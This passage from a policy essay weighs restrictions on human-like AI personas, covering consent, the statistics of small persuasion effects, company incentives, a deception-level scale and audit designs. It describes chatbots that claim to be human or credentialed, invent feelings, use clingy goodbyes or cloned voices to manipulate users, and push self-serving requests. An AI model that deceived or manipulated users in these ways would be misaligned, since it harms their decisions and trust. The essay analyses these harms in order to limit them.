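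Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the comparison with fiction is useful but argue that it doesn't settle the ethical concerns. Unlike a chatbot, a character in a novel can't comment on this evening's news or recommend an insurance policy. A researcher quoted in Neuroscience News warns that friendly AI characters may persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

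Gabriel and colleagues explain that valid consent requires the capacity to decide, a voluntary choice and knowledge of the relevant facts. An adult who picks a flirtatious companion can meet all three conditions for the flirting without having agreed to let it sell them things. Their choice may also become less free over time. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, in which some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, occasionally before their own. The posts can't show how common this is, but they show why consent given at the start may not remain valid.

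The argument from choice is therefore a good reason to let adults have personas they ask for. It gives less support to personas that a company switches on for everyone.

### Small effects and large numbers

Another objection to restrictions is that most persona cues have very little effect. David's name made no detectable difference to trust, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant effect of an "expert" role or a human-like tone on belief change. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which human-like cues in text chats had a small positive effect on people's social responses, which include attitudes, trust and behaviour. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) notes that there is little direct evidence that human-likeness makes people more open to changing their beliefs.

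Supporters of restrictions can answer that small effects add up. If a persona makes people 1 percentage point more likely to comply and 100 million people use it, a million more people comply. But a large audience multiplies benefits as well as harms, so its size doesn't show whether the persona does harm. Suppose the extra million people follow the persona's investment advice. If 800,000 of them gain £50 each and 200,000 lose £300 each, they lose £20 million overall. If the losers lose only £100 each, the group gains £20 million.

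The other weakness is that nobody has established the 1-point effect. Detecting it would take an enormous experiment. If about half of people comply anyway, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is √(0.5/n). Applying the earlier threshold of 2.8 standard errors to a difference of 0.01 gives

n ≈ 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200 people per version.

The experiments on names and pictures had at most several hundred people per version, so their null results are almost no evidence against effects of 1 point. A company with 100 million users could test for effects that small with an experiment on fewer than 0.1% of its users.

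Small effects also weaken one argument against restrictions. If a human name hardly influences anyone, a company loses little influence by giving it up. The remaining loss would fall on users who like the name, and surveys or product trials could measure how much they would miss it.

### Who gains and who pays

A company may profit when users stay longer, buy more or reveal more, while a bad purchase or a leaked secret harms the users. If so, the company has a reason to make its persona more persuasive than users would want. Ferrario and colleagues identify this as a central problem for regulators. In an article on the University of Sydney website, Peter, Riemer and West call it "ill-advised" to rely on AI companies to stop making their systems more human.

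How far this is true depends on the business. A company that earns a commission on each fund has a stronger motive to misuse David's charm than one that charges a flat fee. Manipulation can also drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues found that clingy goodbyes made people more inclined to leave an app for good. But a company can see the extra minutes of use in its data at once, whereas the lost customers show up later and are harder to trace to a particular reply.

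If the incentive is the problem, a regulator could change it and leave the persona alone, for example by banning commissions on an assistant's recommendations. Bakir and McStay, as described by Ferrario and colleagues, recommend judging companion apps by users' well-being instead of their engagement. Such rules would also apply to an assistant that has no persona but is designed to put profit ahead of users. These rules would be harder to enforce than a ban on a specific claim, because well-being is difficult to measure and companies control most of the data.

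Personas may also benefit users. The ethicists in the scoping review mention wider access to care, greater openness to seeking help and less work for clinicians. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues), another Google DeepMind paper, describes the effects of human-like AI as often benign. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) reports some evidence of short-term relief from loneliness, but also cases of dependence and self-harm.

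These benefits need the same scrutiny as the harms. Speech helps people who can't see or read a screen, but it would help them just as much if the assistant never claimed to have feelings. In the tutoring experiment by Jones and Zellou, students preferred the American-accented voice but learned no more from it. People's emotional health was unchanged after a month with a relationship-seeking assistant. People sometimes confide more easily in something that seems less human, so a plain assistant may be better at helping with problems they are ashamed of. There is a good case for keeping speech and a pleasant tone, but it doesn't extend to invented experiences and affection.

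### Stronger levers and the lack of a neutral manner

Restricting personas would not address a more powerful means of persuasion, which is telling a model to use facts and evidence. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this instruction made the model more persuasive but less accurate. A regulator with limited time might do more good by checking the accuracy of assistants' claims than by restricting their personas.

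This is a sound point about priorities, but it doesn't show that persona limits are useless. The same instruction was the least effective at getting people to sign a petition, and a government can regulate both.

El-Sayed and colleagues at DeepMind offer another way to set priorities, ranking means of persuasion by their risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering come at the top, human-likeness is in the middle, and personalisation is at the bottom. They call the ranking "not an exact science", and it doesn't measure how strongly each method persuades. An accurate argument full of facts can be very persuasive without any process harm. The worst persona features, misrepresenting one's identity and faking expertise, count as deception, as do invented statistics. A single rule against material falsehoods could cover them all.

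Another objection is that every assistant has some manner, so regulators have no neutral version to compare a persona with. Even terse answers make an impression, and in the flood-budget experiment the plain assistant was the most persuasive of the four. A machine-like assistant is therefore not automatically safe, which counts against broad calls for non-human design, such as Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design*.

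But a rule can forbid something specific without a neutral baseline. For example, it can bar an assistant from claiming to be a nurse, whatever tone the assistant uses. Freire and colleagues propose avoiding human-like cues that go beyond what the system needs to do its job. They also recommend judging each measure by whether it reduces a particular harm, because an assistant that merely seems less human may be no safer.

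### Levels of deception

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a draft scale for such judgements, intended to prompt discussion. It classifies systems by what they claim about themselves.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A vacuum robot that does not speak | Cleaning, delivery, rescue |
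| 1 | A human-like manner, while making clear that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is just a robot | Most products |
| 2 | Aims of its own, without correcting the user's impression | An exercise coach that says it believes in you | Only with a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | A chatbot that tells a suicidal person it would miss them | Rare emergencies |

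Ferrario and colleagues make a similar distinction. They reviewed 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots, only six of them empirical, and found no basis for accepting or rejecting human-likeness as a whole. Simple features that make a system easier to use may be tolerable, while roles such as friend or therapist carry expectations of loyalty and care that the system can't meet.

Sorting personas by their claims fits the evidence from Kirk and colleagues. Their AI claimed feelings and experiences, and it affected attachment more clearly than names or pictures have affected trust. But a correction can lower a persona's level on the scale a lot. Babel and colleagues would move a vacuum robot that says it loves its work from Level 3 to Level 1 if it added that it was joking and can't love. The experiment with truck drivers suggests that a human-like manner can still influence people after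 such a statement, so a company could lower a persona's level without changing its effect very much.

Babel and colleagues also want users to give explicit consent at every level, through a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks. This is hardest to apply at Level 3. A person in a suicidal crisis can't sit through that conversation. Someone who agreed beforehand to hear invented affection may not believe it, so the consent that would justify the deception could also make it ineffective.

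### Five possible restrictions

The arguments support some restrictions better than others, and each would need different evidence.

| Restriction | Evidence needed | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claims to be human or to hold a credential | A record of the claim and proof that it is false | Interruptions to role play | Vague titles such as "care specialist"; dodging the question |
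| Plain default, with personas by choice | A long trial that randomly assigns the default | Some people who would benefit never find the setting | Repeated prompts to switch; an unpleasant plain version |
| Limits in finance, health and politics, and for minors | Tests in each field, with real stakes where possible | Less warmth where some users want it; age checks | Calling health advice "wellness"; false birth dates |
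| No matching of the voice to the user | A trial in which the voice slowly becomes more like the user's | Loss of accents that users find easier to understand | "Recommended" voices that an algorithm picks for their sales |
| Testing before release | A randomised comparison with a plain version | Time and money, especially for small developers | Testing a mild persona and releasing a warmer one |

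**False claims.** The case for restricting false claims depends least on the size of persona effects, because a false claim that affects a decision harms the decision-making process even if the decision turns out well. An exception for role play that the user has set up would preserve most fiction. The rule should also cover how a company describes its service, since a service can lead users to believe they are talking to a human even if the chatbot never says so. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a research review, cites the criticism that Koko, a peer counselling app, deceived its users by giving them replies from ChatGPT instead of from other people.

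A plain default might be a friendly assistant with no human photograph, invented past or claims to have feelings. Users could add a character if they wanted one. A company could measure the effect by randomly giving new users a plain or a warm default and comparing everyone in the two groups, including those who switch.

Freire and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to regularly ask users to adjust a chatbot's personality, as in a role-playing game, to remind them that it is a construction. But people may also grow fonder of a character they have shaped, which Oh and colleagues suspected had happened with participants who picked their own. Restrictions also need to account for existing users. When Replika's developers made its companions more distant, some users felt "heartbroken", so Gabriel and colleagues recommend involving users in such changes.

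Limits on persona features in sensitive fields would have to apply by topic rather than by product, because a general assistant can move from recipes to pensions within one conversation. An assistant called David could keep its name but stop mentioning personal experiences when discussing money. Limits are harder to set for health, because a warm manner might help a frightened patient but also make bad advice more convincing. The large trials of political persuasion seldom varied the persona, so a limit in politics would rest more on the importance of elections than on a measured effect.

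The argument from informed choice has much less force for children, who may lack the capacity to consent. This justifies restricting persona features on weaker evidence than would be needed for adults. Babel and colleagues also describe a practical difficulty they call the "Santa Claus AI". If a learning companion pretends to enjoy a child's reading, someone has to decide when and how to tell the child the truth.

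**Voice matching.** The experiment in which players trusted a clone of their own voice supports restricting voice matching more than it supports banning human-sounding voices in general. Users may also fail to notice the imitation, in which case they can't consent to it. A narrow rule would stop companies from using recordings of users to select or alter the assistant's voice without asking, but still let users pick an accent from a menu. An auditor could calculate how closely the assigned voices resemble their users' voices on average, then shuffle the assigned voices among users at random and recalculate. If the company had ignored users' voices, the two averages would be about the same.

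Gabriel and colleagues propose testing human-like cues in a closed environment before release, and Ferrario and colleagues call for "cue audits". El-Sayed and colleagues describe tests they were developing in which a model tries to persuade paid participants to do something harmless, such as download a fake virus. These tests would measure the model's overall persuasiveness. To isolate the persona's effect, a developer would need to run the same model with and without it, keeping the facts and requests the same.

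The test should also distinguish good compliance from bad. Suppose an assistant's advice is right 90% of the time, and a persona makes people 2 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. The share of correct decisions then rises by

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points.

This persona would fail a test that counted only compliance, although it helps users on average. Extra compliance doesn't help users when the assistant asks for data it doesn't need or recommends an overpriced product. Developers could therefore measure compliance with correct advice, incorrect advice and self-serving requests separately, and set a limit for the last two.

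A company could pass too easily by testing so few people that nothing reached statistical significance, so the rule should require evidence that the effect is below the limit. This takes a large sample. If the true effect were close to zero, a test at the usual significance level, with slightly less than the usual statistical power, would need about 1,600 people per version for a limit of 5 points and around 40,000 for a limit of 1 point. Regulators could apply the 5-point limit to small developers and the 1-point limit to the largest companies.

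Even a large test before release would miss attachment that takes months to develop, and developers can change a persona overnight by editing the system prompt. They would therefore have to repeat the test after major changes and keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the plain version for comparison.
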